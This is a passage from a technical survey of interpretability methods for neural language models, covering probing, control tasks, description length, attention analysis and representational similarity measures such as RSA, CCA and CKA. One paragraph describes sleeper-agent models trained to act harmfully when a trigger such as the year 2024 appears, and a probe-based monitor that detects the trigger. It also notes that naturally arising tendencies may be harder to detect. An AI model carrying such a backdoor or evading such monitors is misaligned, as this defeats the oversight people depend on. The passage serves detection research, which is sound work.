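Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that one should restrain the probe at all. In their view, probing is a way to estimate the mutual information between the property and the representation:

$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(z) - H_g(z \mid h).$$

Here $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Nobody can compute $H(z \mid h)$ directly, but the probe's average loss on new data, $H_g(z \mid h)$, is never smaller than it. A probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. This means researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because if an MLP gets more information from a vector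 than a linear probe does, that information must already have been in the vector.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best probe for such a task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since anyone who learns a language has to memorise its words.

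In place of a control task, they use a control function $c$, which removes something from the representation, and compute the information gain:

$$G(z,h,c) = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h)).$$

Their main control function replaces BERT's vector for a word with the word's static embedding from fastText, so the gain is the information that comes from the context. They estimated this gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs with different settings for each estimate and keeping the best.

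For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and the probe on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, it was positive in all eleven and largest in English, at 0.55 bits (12.2%). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what BERT knows about syntax, because most words are hardly ambiguous.

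In Turkish, the estimated gain for part of speech was −0.13 bits. A real gain cannot be negative, since applying a function to a vector cannot add information to it. The estimate was negative because the probes had only about 38,000 words of training data and extracted the tags less easily from BERT than from fastText. So the figures partly measure ease of extraction, which the theory was supposed to exclude.

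Pimentel and colleagues point out a more serious problem with their own theory. Their proof that BERT's representations contain as much information as the sentence rests on the mild assumption that no two words in context get identical vectors. It does not depend on what BERT has learned, so an untrained network would meet the condition too. With a perfect probe, the gain over a static embedding would measure only how much context matters for tagging in a given language, and nothing about the network. They therefore recommend that future work concentrate on defining ease of extraction.

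### Description length

Voita and Titov offer such a definition. Suppose that Alice has the vectors and the correct tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she would need $-\sum_i \log_2 p(z_i \mid h_i)$ bits, which is the probe's total loss, since a tag to which the probe assigns high probability takes few bits to send. But Bob has no probe, so the message must also include the information he needs to obtain one. The total number of bits is the description length, which is short only if the probe is both accurate and easy to specify or learn.

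Their online code never sends the probe. Alice transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on these tags, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that end at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on up to 100% of the data. With $K$ possible tags and blocks that end at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the length is

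$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{g_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a few examples are enough to learn the property, most of the message is cheap. The alternative, a variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. It saves bits by sending a weight less precisely where precision makes little difference, and it removes units that the probe can do without.

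Voita and Titov (2020) tested both the variational and online codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A word embedding contains no context, so it does not show whether "love" is a noun or a verb, whereas the random tag of "love" never changes. The variational code nevertheless needed only 163 kilobits for the real tags, compared with 267 for the random ones. After pruning, the hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for the real tags but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe sizes tested, but the description length was shorter for the real tags at all ten.

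Description length is also less sensitive than accuracy to the random seed. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was less accurate (97.38% against 97.48%). The description length was clearly shorter for the first layer every time.

Code length usually separates trained from untrained networks. For the type of phrase, the variational code took 603 kilobits with the trained first layer and 877 with the untrained one. For coreference on the second layer, however, the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). When the difference is small, the result can depend on which code is used.

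Like accuracy, description length depends on the probe and the data, and it measures how easily a property can be extracted, not whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites some evidence that the two are related. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easy to extract by this measure.

### Control datasets

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), as Belinkov describes it, trained the original model on control datasets in which every example has the same value of $z$. For instance, one could train a network to judge film reviews using only sentences in the past tense. Tense would then not help the network tell good reviews from bad ones. If a probe can still predict tense when tested on a mixture of past and present sentences, its success does not show that the task required tense.

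Experiments have found that probes can learn properties that a network has no use for, since the network may simply pass on differences in its input. This weakens the common argument that if a researcher finds syntax in a translation system, the system must need syntax to translate. The method used in these experiments also works for properties of whole sentences, where control tasks are hard to build, but it requires retraining the model, which is feasible for a small classifier but would be very expensive for a large language model.

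### Simple or complex probes

Researchers disagree about probes partly because they want to know different things. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound for finding out whether a property is encoded, though their own proof already settles that question. How easily a property can be extracted depends by definition on the probe's limits, so a score means little unless one knows what kind of probe produced it. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal whether the information is in a form that later layers could easily use.

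Powerful probes are risky because they can find almost anything. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) about a related method, which maps a network's states onto the steps of an algorithm. If the mapping is complex enough, it can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm the researcher chooses.

However, linear probes may miss structure that the network uses. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) added a non-linear function to Hewitt and Manning's probe and found BERT's syntax more accessible. There was reason to expect the function to help because it resembles the calculation in BERT's own attention. This seems a better way to choose a complex probe than adding hidden layers until the score goes up. Belinkov also mentions a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex, so that readers can judge the trade-off themselves.

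Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the argument between Hewitt and Liang and Pimentel and colleagues. They write the probe's loss as

$$H_g(z \mid h) = H(z) - I(z;h) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities $p$. The loss can be low because $h$ contains much information about $z$ or because the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang were therefore right to distinguish the two. Zhu and Rudzicz then computed selectivity from losses instead of accuracies and compared it with the estimated information gain. Apart from constants, both have an error of the form

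$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, g_c),$$

in which $c$ marks the control condition. Both criteria work well if the probe fits the real and control conditions about equally well, and nobody can check this directly because the true probabilities are unknown.

Belinkov accepts their conclusion that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but both claims need qualification. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, so the equivalence holds for an idealised control task. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of the representation, because the word determines the label. If they were independent, no probe could predict them better than chance on new sentences, yet the linear probe got 71.2% right.

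In their experiments, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for part of speech with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one computed from accuracy and the other from loss, had a similar correlation, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, which suggests that the choice between accuracy and loss can reorder the probes as much as the choice of control. By both criteria, small probes are usually better, and it helps to penalise large weights slightly.

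### How much data a probe needs

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. More data makes a comparison more reliable but also gives the probe more opportunity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut their training set to about 10% or 1% of the sentences, selectivity for part of speech rose, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones. For dependency links, the same cuts considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

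Zhu and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot study that compares two set-ups, such as two models with the same probe. If their accuracies are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the error of each should be less than $\varepsilon = |R_1 - R_2|/2$, so that their order cannot change. A standard result from learning theory then gives the number of training examples:

$$n = \frac{2 \ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

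Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes that training could produce and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of error. Halving the difference one wants to detect quadruples the data required.

The numbers are less useful. For a probe with $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each, Zhu and colleagues set the number of possible probes, $|\mathcal{F}|$, to $2^{32} \times (D+1)$, but the correct count is $2^{32(D+1)}$. In their example with 4,096 dimensions and an error of five points, this correction raises the number of examples required from about 40,000 to about 73 million, far more than any probing study uses.

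Their other, more practical recommendation is to repeatedly draw samples from the test results, check each time whether the difference between the set-ups is statistically significant, and aim for a significant result in at least 80% of the draws. If the pilot study shows a difference of only half a point, there may be no real difference, and collecting more data would not help.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

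Researchers still use all of these tools, often on questions that have little to do with grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran the structural probe on 32 models to compare its scores with the models' grammatical behaviour. They first subtracted each word's embedding from its vector in the later layers, to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. They also trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of words with the same part of speech. Its performance should reflect the general quality of a model's vectors more than the syntax they encode.

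*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its probes predict whether patching a state from the reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

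*Refit the Probe* (2026) also uses shuffled labels, in networks trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. The control probes stayed at chance, while nearly all the real ones scored close to 100%. This rules out the possibility that the real probes relied only on position in the sequence. But a shuffled label has no fixed connection with any input, so even a probe that memorized its training examples would fail on new ones. The test therefore does not measure a probe's capacity to memorize, which Hewitt and Liang's control task was designed to measure. The study also repeated part of its analysis with an MLP to check whether the linear probe had missed something. Where the linear probe had found little, the MLP generally did worse (0.525 against 0.560 in one case).

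Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening in the model. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the information that the probe found. They also recommend control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, and repeated runs with different seeds and data. They do not consider probes alone a sound basis for judging whether a model is safe.

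They do endorse probes for detecting problems, and describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents". These are models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024, and then to do something harmful. The detector needs only a few pairs of prompts, for example one in which the assistant answers "yes" to the question whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the average activations gives a direction,

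$$u_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{yes}}[f_l(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no}}[f_l(x)],$$

and the score of a new prompt is the product of its activations with $u_l$. Although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

This kind of monitor can be useful even if the model never relies on the direction $u_l$, as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the monitor worked so well because the trigger changes the activations so much that many different directions would separate the two groups. If so, the result may depend heavily on how the researchers built these models, and a harmful tendency that arose in ordinary training could be much harder to detect.

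## Correlation and similarity analyses

A probe learns its task from labelled examples, so its score depends partly on how well it learns. Correlation and similarity analyses instead compare activations directly with a linguistic property or with another set of activations. Because these methods train no classifier, researchers don't need to control a probe's capacity, but they still have to choose a similarity measure, and two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same data.

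### Single activations

The simplest comparison takes one activation $a$ and one numerical property $z$, such as a word's depth in the syntax tree, and computes Pearson's correlation coefficient over all the words $i$ of a corpus:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}}.$$

The bars stand for averages. The result is 1 if the two quantities always rise and fall in proportion, −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. When a property has no numerical scale, such as which phoneme a speaker is pronouncing, researchers can compare a unit's average activation for each label. Belinkov and Glass list a 2015 study of a speech model that used this method.

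A researcher who does not yet know which property to test can run a corpus through the network and list the contexts in which a unit has its highest activations, as in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). This assumes that high activations are the important ones. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) used such lists to study a language model that processes one character at a time. One unit seemed to recognise complete words, including words inside other words, such as "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". It might have marked the end of a familiar linguistic unit or simply predicted a space. Over the whole training set, its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the model's predicted probability of a space coming next, which favours the first explanation.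 However, the coefficient detects only linear relations, so the unit could still contribute to predicting spaces in some contexts.

### Attention weights and grammatical relations

An attention weight connects two words, so researchers can easily compare it with relations between words, such as the one between a verb and its object. For each word, they find the other word that receives the highest weight and check whether an annotator linked the two.

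In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) studied a system that translates film subtitles from English into Russian. Translating "it" correctly requires the gender of the Russian noun that "it" refers to, and that noun is often in the previous sentence. They built the system to receive information from that sentence only through a single attention layer. They selected cases in which CoreNLP, a program that links pronouns to nouns, had found the noun in the previous sentence.

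The most heavily weighted word agreed with CoreNLP in 69% of the cases with "it". Picking a noun at random also scored 69%, and picking the last noun scored 72%, because most of the sentences had only one noun. When Voita and colleagues kept only sentences with several nouns, attention scored 58%, the last noun 52% and a random noun 40%. They also asked people to annotate 500 of these harder examples. Where the annotators found a noun, attention agreed with them 72% of the time, compared with 77% for CoreNLP and 54% for the last noun.

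A match of this kind is still not evidence that the translation depends on the weights, but Voita and colleagues have separate evidence that it does. Replacing the previous sentence with a random one removed about two thirds of the system's gain in translation quality. The gain was also large where "it" had to be feminine (4.8 BLEU points) and small where it had to be masculine (0.3), the gender a system without context usually guesses. The weights alone would have been misleading for "I". The system gave almost as much attention to the previous sentence for "I" as for "it", but when "I" was linked to that sentence, its translations were no better than those of a system without context.

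*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) tested all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT model on newspaper sentences with annotated dependency trees. For each dependency relation, the baseline picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best, such as the next word.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
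| Possessor and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each figure is for the best of 144 heads, tried in both directions, so a gain of 0.2 points means nothing, but the gain of 46.8 points for direct objects is far too large to come from this selection. No head does well on syntax as a whole, and even the best head for subjects, which determine verb agreement, finds little more than half of them. BERT therefore seems to distribute syntactic information over several heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small probe on word embeddings and the attention weights of all the heads, and it found the right link for 77% of the words.

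High attention weights can also be unimportant. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates pieces of text. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to this marker when its function doesn't apply, for instance when a head that links objects to verbs is processing a word that is not a noun. A gradient-based measure supports this explanation, since changing the weights on the marker hardly affects the output. Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern in their translation system, which gave most of its attention to the markers at the beginning and end of the previous sentence. Both teams ignored such markers when scoring the matches.

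### The ABX test

The ABX test uses distances between vectors and needs only three inputs at a time. Alishahi and colleagues applied a version of it to the syllables "be" (A), "me" (B) and "my" (X). "My" shares its consonant with "me" and has no phoneme in common with "be". A network that recognises an "m" regardless of the following vowel should therefore give "my" a vector closer to that of "me":

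$$d(A,X) > d(B,X).$$

They tested 34,288 such triples, where guessing would score 50%. The raw sound features scored 72%, the convolutional layer 73%, and the five recurrent layers 83%, 84%, 80%, 77% and 75%. The final vector for the utterance scored only 67%, less than the raw sound features.

A probe can assign zero weight to dimensions unrelated to phonemes, but a distance includes every dimension. The ABX score is therefore high only if phonemes account for much of the difference between the vectors, and vectors with a low score may still encode phonemes.

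### Measures for whole sets of representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) extends the idea to all pairs of inputs. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brain activity with other data, where nobody can say which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose $n$ sentences and record one vector for each.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of vectors, for instance the cosine of the angle between them.
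3. Compute the similarity of the same pairs in the second representation.
4. Correlate the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ similarities.

With $s_X(i,j)$ for the similarity of sentences $i$ and $j$ in the first representation and $s_Y(i,j)$ in the second, the score is

$$\mathrm{RSA} = r\big(\{s_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{s_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

The second representation can be something other than vectors, such as a set of syntax trees, as long as there is a way to measure how similar two trees are.

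Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the activations themselves. Let $X$ be a table with one row per sentence and one column per neuron, let $Y$ be the same for the other network, and subtract the average from every column. CCA looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv).$$

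It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until it has as many pairs as the smaller network has neurons. The similarity score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ or of their squares.

Plain CCA gives a tiny, noisy direction as much weight as the main one. Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its main directions of variation, keeping enough of them to explain, say, 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but takes a weighted average,

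$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i = Xw_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the original activations.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

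$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, which are tables of dot products between sentences. CKA is therefore a relative of RSA, although the formula seems to compare neurons.

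### Four sentences by hand

Suppose that two small networks with two neurons each produce these vectors:

| Sentence | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| The dogs bark | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| The cat sleeps | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| The cats sleep | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In both networks, the first neuron encodes grammatical number and the second encodes the animal. The animal makes the larger difference in X, while grammatical number makes the larger difference in Y. Every column already has a mean of zero.

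For RSA, the cosines of the six pairs (1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4) are 0.6, −0.6, −1, −1, −0.6 and 0.6 in X, and −0.6, 0.6, −1, −1, 0.6 and −0.6 in Y. The correlation between the two lists is −0.04. "The dog barks" is most similar to "The dogs bark" in X but to "The cat sleeps" in Y.

For CKA, the products of the columns are

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

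The numerator is $8^2 + 8^2 = 128$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{272}\times\sqrt{272} = 272$, so CKA is 0.47. The CCA score is 1 because the two networks' number neurons correlate perfectly, as do their animal neurons. SVCCA also gives 1 if it keeps 99% of the variance. If it kept only 75%, it would retain only the animal neuron in X and only the number neuron in Y, and the score would drop to 0.

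All of these results are correct. CCA shows that a linear probe could read the same information from either network, while RSA and CKA show that the networks arrange the sentences differently. Much of the gap between RSA and CKA arises because CKA counts each sentence's similarity to itself and RSA does not. The four self-similarity terms contribute 100 of the 128 in CKA's numerator. These terms usually matter less with more sentences, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sentences.

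### What each measure ignores

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the representations never changes the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of such transformations: reordering the neurons, rotating or mirroring the vectors, multiplying everything by one constant, adding a constant vector, applying any invertible linear map, and applying such a map and then adding a constant vector. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, but it cannot flatten any completely. In the example above, such a map turns X into Y.

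| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores every invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA with cosines | Yes | Yes | No |

All five measures ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every sentence's representation doesn't affect CCA and CKA, which subtract the averages first, but it changes the cosines in RSA. Whether a measure should ignore rotation depends on the representation. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and rotating those embeddings would destroy the meaning of the axes.

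Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argue that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map applied to the activations. Multiplying the activations $X$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged, because $(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$. They therefore treat $X$ and $XA$ as the same representation.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a measure breaks down when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are data points. Suppose that a researcher records BERT's vectors, which have 768 numbers, for 500 sentences, and also draws 500 random vectors of the same length. If the vectors in each set are linearly independent, there is always an invertible $A$ with

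$$XA = Y,$$

because 500 points in 768 dimensions leave enough freedom to move each one wherever one likes. A measure that ignores $A$ must then give BERT and the random vectors the same similarity to any third network. The proof extends both tables with extra rows until they are square and invertible, and multiplies the inverse of one by the other to get $A$.

They add that invertible linear maps affect training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also end up with similar main directions, so the relative size of directions seems to carry information. They find mutual information even less useful, since it stays the same under every invertible transformation, linear or not. Pimentel and colleagues had much the same difficulty with probes.

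### Matching layers across training runs

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another network, then counted how often that layer was at the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, at most 15.1% for SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA.

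These impressive figures come from convolutional networks for images. The paper's appendix reports the same test on the encoders of ten transformers that translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens. Every measure did reasonably well on the transformers, and linear CKA was not the best.

| Measure | Image networks (%) | Transformers, block output (%) | Transformers, after adding it to the stream (%) |
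|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

This test therefore gives no reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA for the residual stream of a language model, provided the data set is large. A non-linear version of CKA reached 98.1% there, but only with one of three settings of a parameter that controls how much small distances count. CKA did show that attention and feed-forward blocks differ in the scale of their activations at one point in the transformers. CCA cannot detect this difference because it ignores scale.

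### Too few sentences or too few neurons

CKA also tends to be too high when there are few sentences and the layers are wide. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. If all the sentence vectors in each network have the same length and are exactly at right angles, each sentence is similar only to itself, and CKA equals 1 even when the two networks share nothing. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator of the quantity on which CKA is based, and a comparison with random vectors of the same size would also expose the problem.

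CCA and CKA both underestimate the true similarity between representations when calculated from too few neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) showed this for comparisons between artificial networks and brains, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons. The main directions of variation calculated from a few neurons deviate from those of the whole population, and directions with little variance deviate most.

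The error can reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation with 200 stimuli, Kang and colleagues built one model that matched the simulated brain on its three directions of largest variance, and another that matched it on the next three and was more similar overall. With only 30 sampled neurons, the first model appeared more similar. Their correction estimates how quickly variance declines across the true directions, calculates how much sampling has distorted those directions, and reverses as much of the distortion as possible. In another simulation, where the true similarity was 1, the corrected estimate was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. However, the method assumes that the variances follow a power law, and it can recover only the directions of largest variance. When Kang and colleagues applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys, all the similarities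 increased and the ranking of some models changed.

Kang and colleagues cite a proof that RSA is equivalent to CKA after an extra centring step, so RSA has the same weakness. This would affect comparisons with brain recordings, and probably also studies that sample a few neurons from a wide layer. It does not affect comparisons between two language models when researchers record every neuron.

Even an accurate score for how similar two networks' representations are is weak evidence about their behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks can produce similar outputs from different representations, and different outputs from representations that look similar. They recommend measuring the similarity of both representations and outputs.

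### Representations and syntax trees

In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used RSA to compare a network's sentence vectors with syntax trees. Predicting a whole tree would require a complicated probe, but RSA needs only a similarity score for each pair of trees. They computed this score with a tree kernel, which counts the fragments two trees share. They divided this count by the geometric mean of the counts for each tree compared with itself, so that identical trees score 1.

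A parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of large fragments. At $\lambda = 1$ they count fully, and at 0.5 they count for less.

They first tried the method on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), whose structure is known exactly. They trained one LSTM encoder to compute the last digit of an expression's value, one to predict the depth of its tree, and one to rewrite the expression with each operator before its operands. The scores below are correlations, and the kernel uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

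| Encoder | Probe for depth | RSA with depth | RSA with tree kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Trained on value | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trained on depth | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Trained on rewriting | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Probing and RSA can give very different results for the same encoder. A probe predicts depth fairly well from the encoder trained on value (0.70), but RSA shows almost no correspondence with depth (0.05), because the overall arrangement of the encoder's vectors mostly reflects other things.

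The untrained encoder's negative score means that expressions with more similar trees tend to have less similar vectors. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute this to most pairs having very low similarity under the kernel but similar vectors in the untrained encoder. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a correlation does not depend on how high either set of similarity scores is overall. Training has to overcome the negative correlation whatever its cause, so they consider the difference between the trained and untrained scores (0.86 for the rewriting encoder) a better estimate of what the network learned than the raw score of 0.53.

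They also proposed a compromise between RSA and a probe. It computes each sentence's similarity to 200 reference sentences, once with the network's vectors and once with the trees, and fits a linear regression to predict the tree similarities from the vector similarities. Like a probe, this regression can concentrate on the relevant part of the representation. The table gives the results for English sentences, whose trees contained only structure and no words.

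| Encoder | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | Regression, λ = 0.5 | Regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Trained BERT's best layer beats the baselines in every column, and the scores peak between layers 15 and 22 of 24. But at $\lambda = 0.5$, word counts, which ignore word order, correlate with the trees slightly better than BERT's last layer does, presumably because sentence length and function words are related to the structure. Without the word-count score, an RSA score of 0.16 would be easy to misread as evidence of syntax.

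### Similarity between language models

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared every layer of several versions of ELMo, BERT, GPT and XLNet, another transformer, on the same newspaper sentences. They used CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA for whole layers. For individual neurons, they found the neuron in the other layer with the highest correlation and averaged the results:

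$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\max_{k'}\ \mathrm{corr}(x_k,\,y_{k'}).$$

Models of different designs had fairly similar representations according to CKA, but little in common according to the neuron measure. The results can differ because rotating a representation affects the neuron measure but not CKA. In the four-sentence example, the neuron score is 1 because each neuron in X matches one in Y perfectly. Rotating Y by 45 degrees makes each of its neurons mix number with the animal, which lowers the score to 0.67 but leaves CCA, CKA and RSA unchanged. A third measure used by Wu and colleagues, which predicts each neuron from all the neurons of the other layer, gave the highest similarity across models. Different models therefore seem to encode much of the same information but distribute it differently over their neurons.

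Attention heads showed the opposite pattern. Different models often had individual heads with similar weights, but the full sets of heads in their layers differed.

Lower layers were more alike across models than higher ones, probably because they are closer to the input, which is the same for all models. A transformer version of ELMo was more similar to GPT than to BERT or XLNet. Since ELMo and GPT both predict the next word (ELMo in both directions), the training task appears to matter as well as the design. Models of the same family also tended to share training data, and Wu and colleagues could not completely isolate its influence. But even untrained models were more similar to models in their own family than to those in other families, so part of the similarity comes from the design alone.

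They also subtracted each layer's average SVCCA similarity from its average neuron similarity to measure how concentrated information is in single neurons. This score mostly rose towards the higher layers. It is hard to interpret because it depends on which other models are in the comparison, and because the two measures are constructed differently and don't share a scale.

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on tasks such as sentiment classification and found that the top layers changed most. They then tried freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. This shortened training, and performance remained comparable.

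### Probes and similarity analysis on the same speech networks

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared probes and RSA on three speech networks: a transformer and a recurrent network that transcribe speech, and a recurrent network that matches spoken captions with images. They also examined a copy of each network with random weights, reasoning that a good method should clearly separate the trained network from its untrained copy.

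They applied both methods at two scales. At the local scale, a linear probe predicted the phoneme from the activations at a single moment, and RSA compared the similarity of two moments with whether they belonged to the same phoneme. At the global scale, they averaged the activations over the whole utterance. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred in it, and RSA compared pairs of utterances with the similarity of their phoneme strings,

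$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Levenshtein}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

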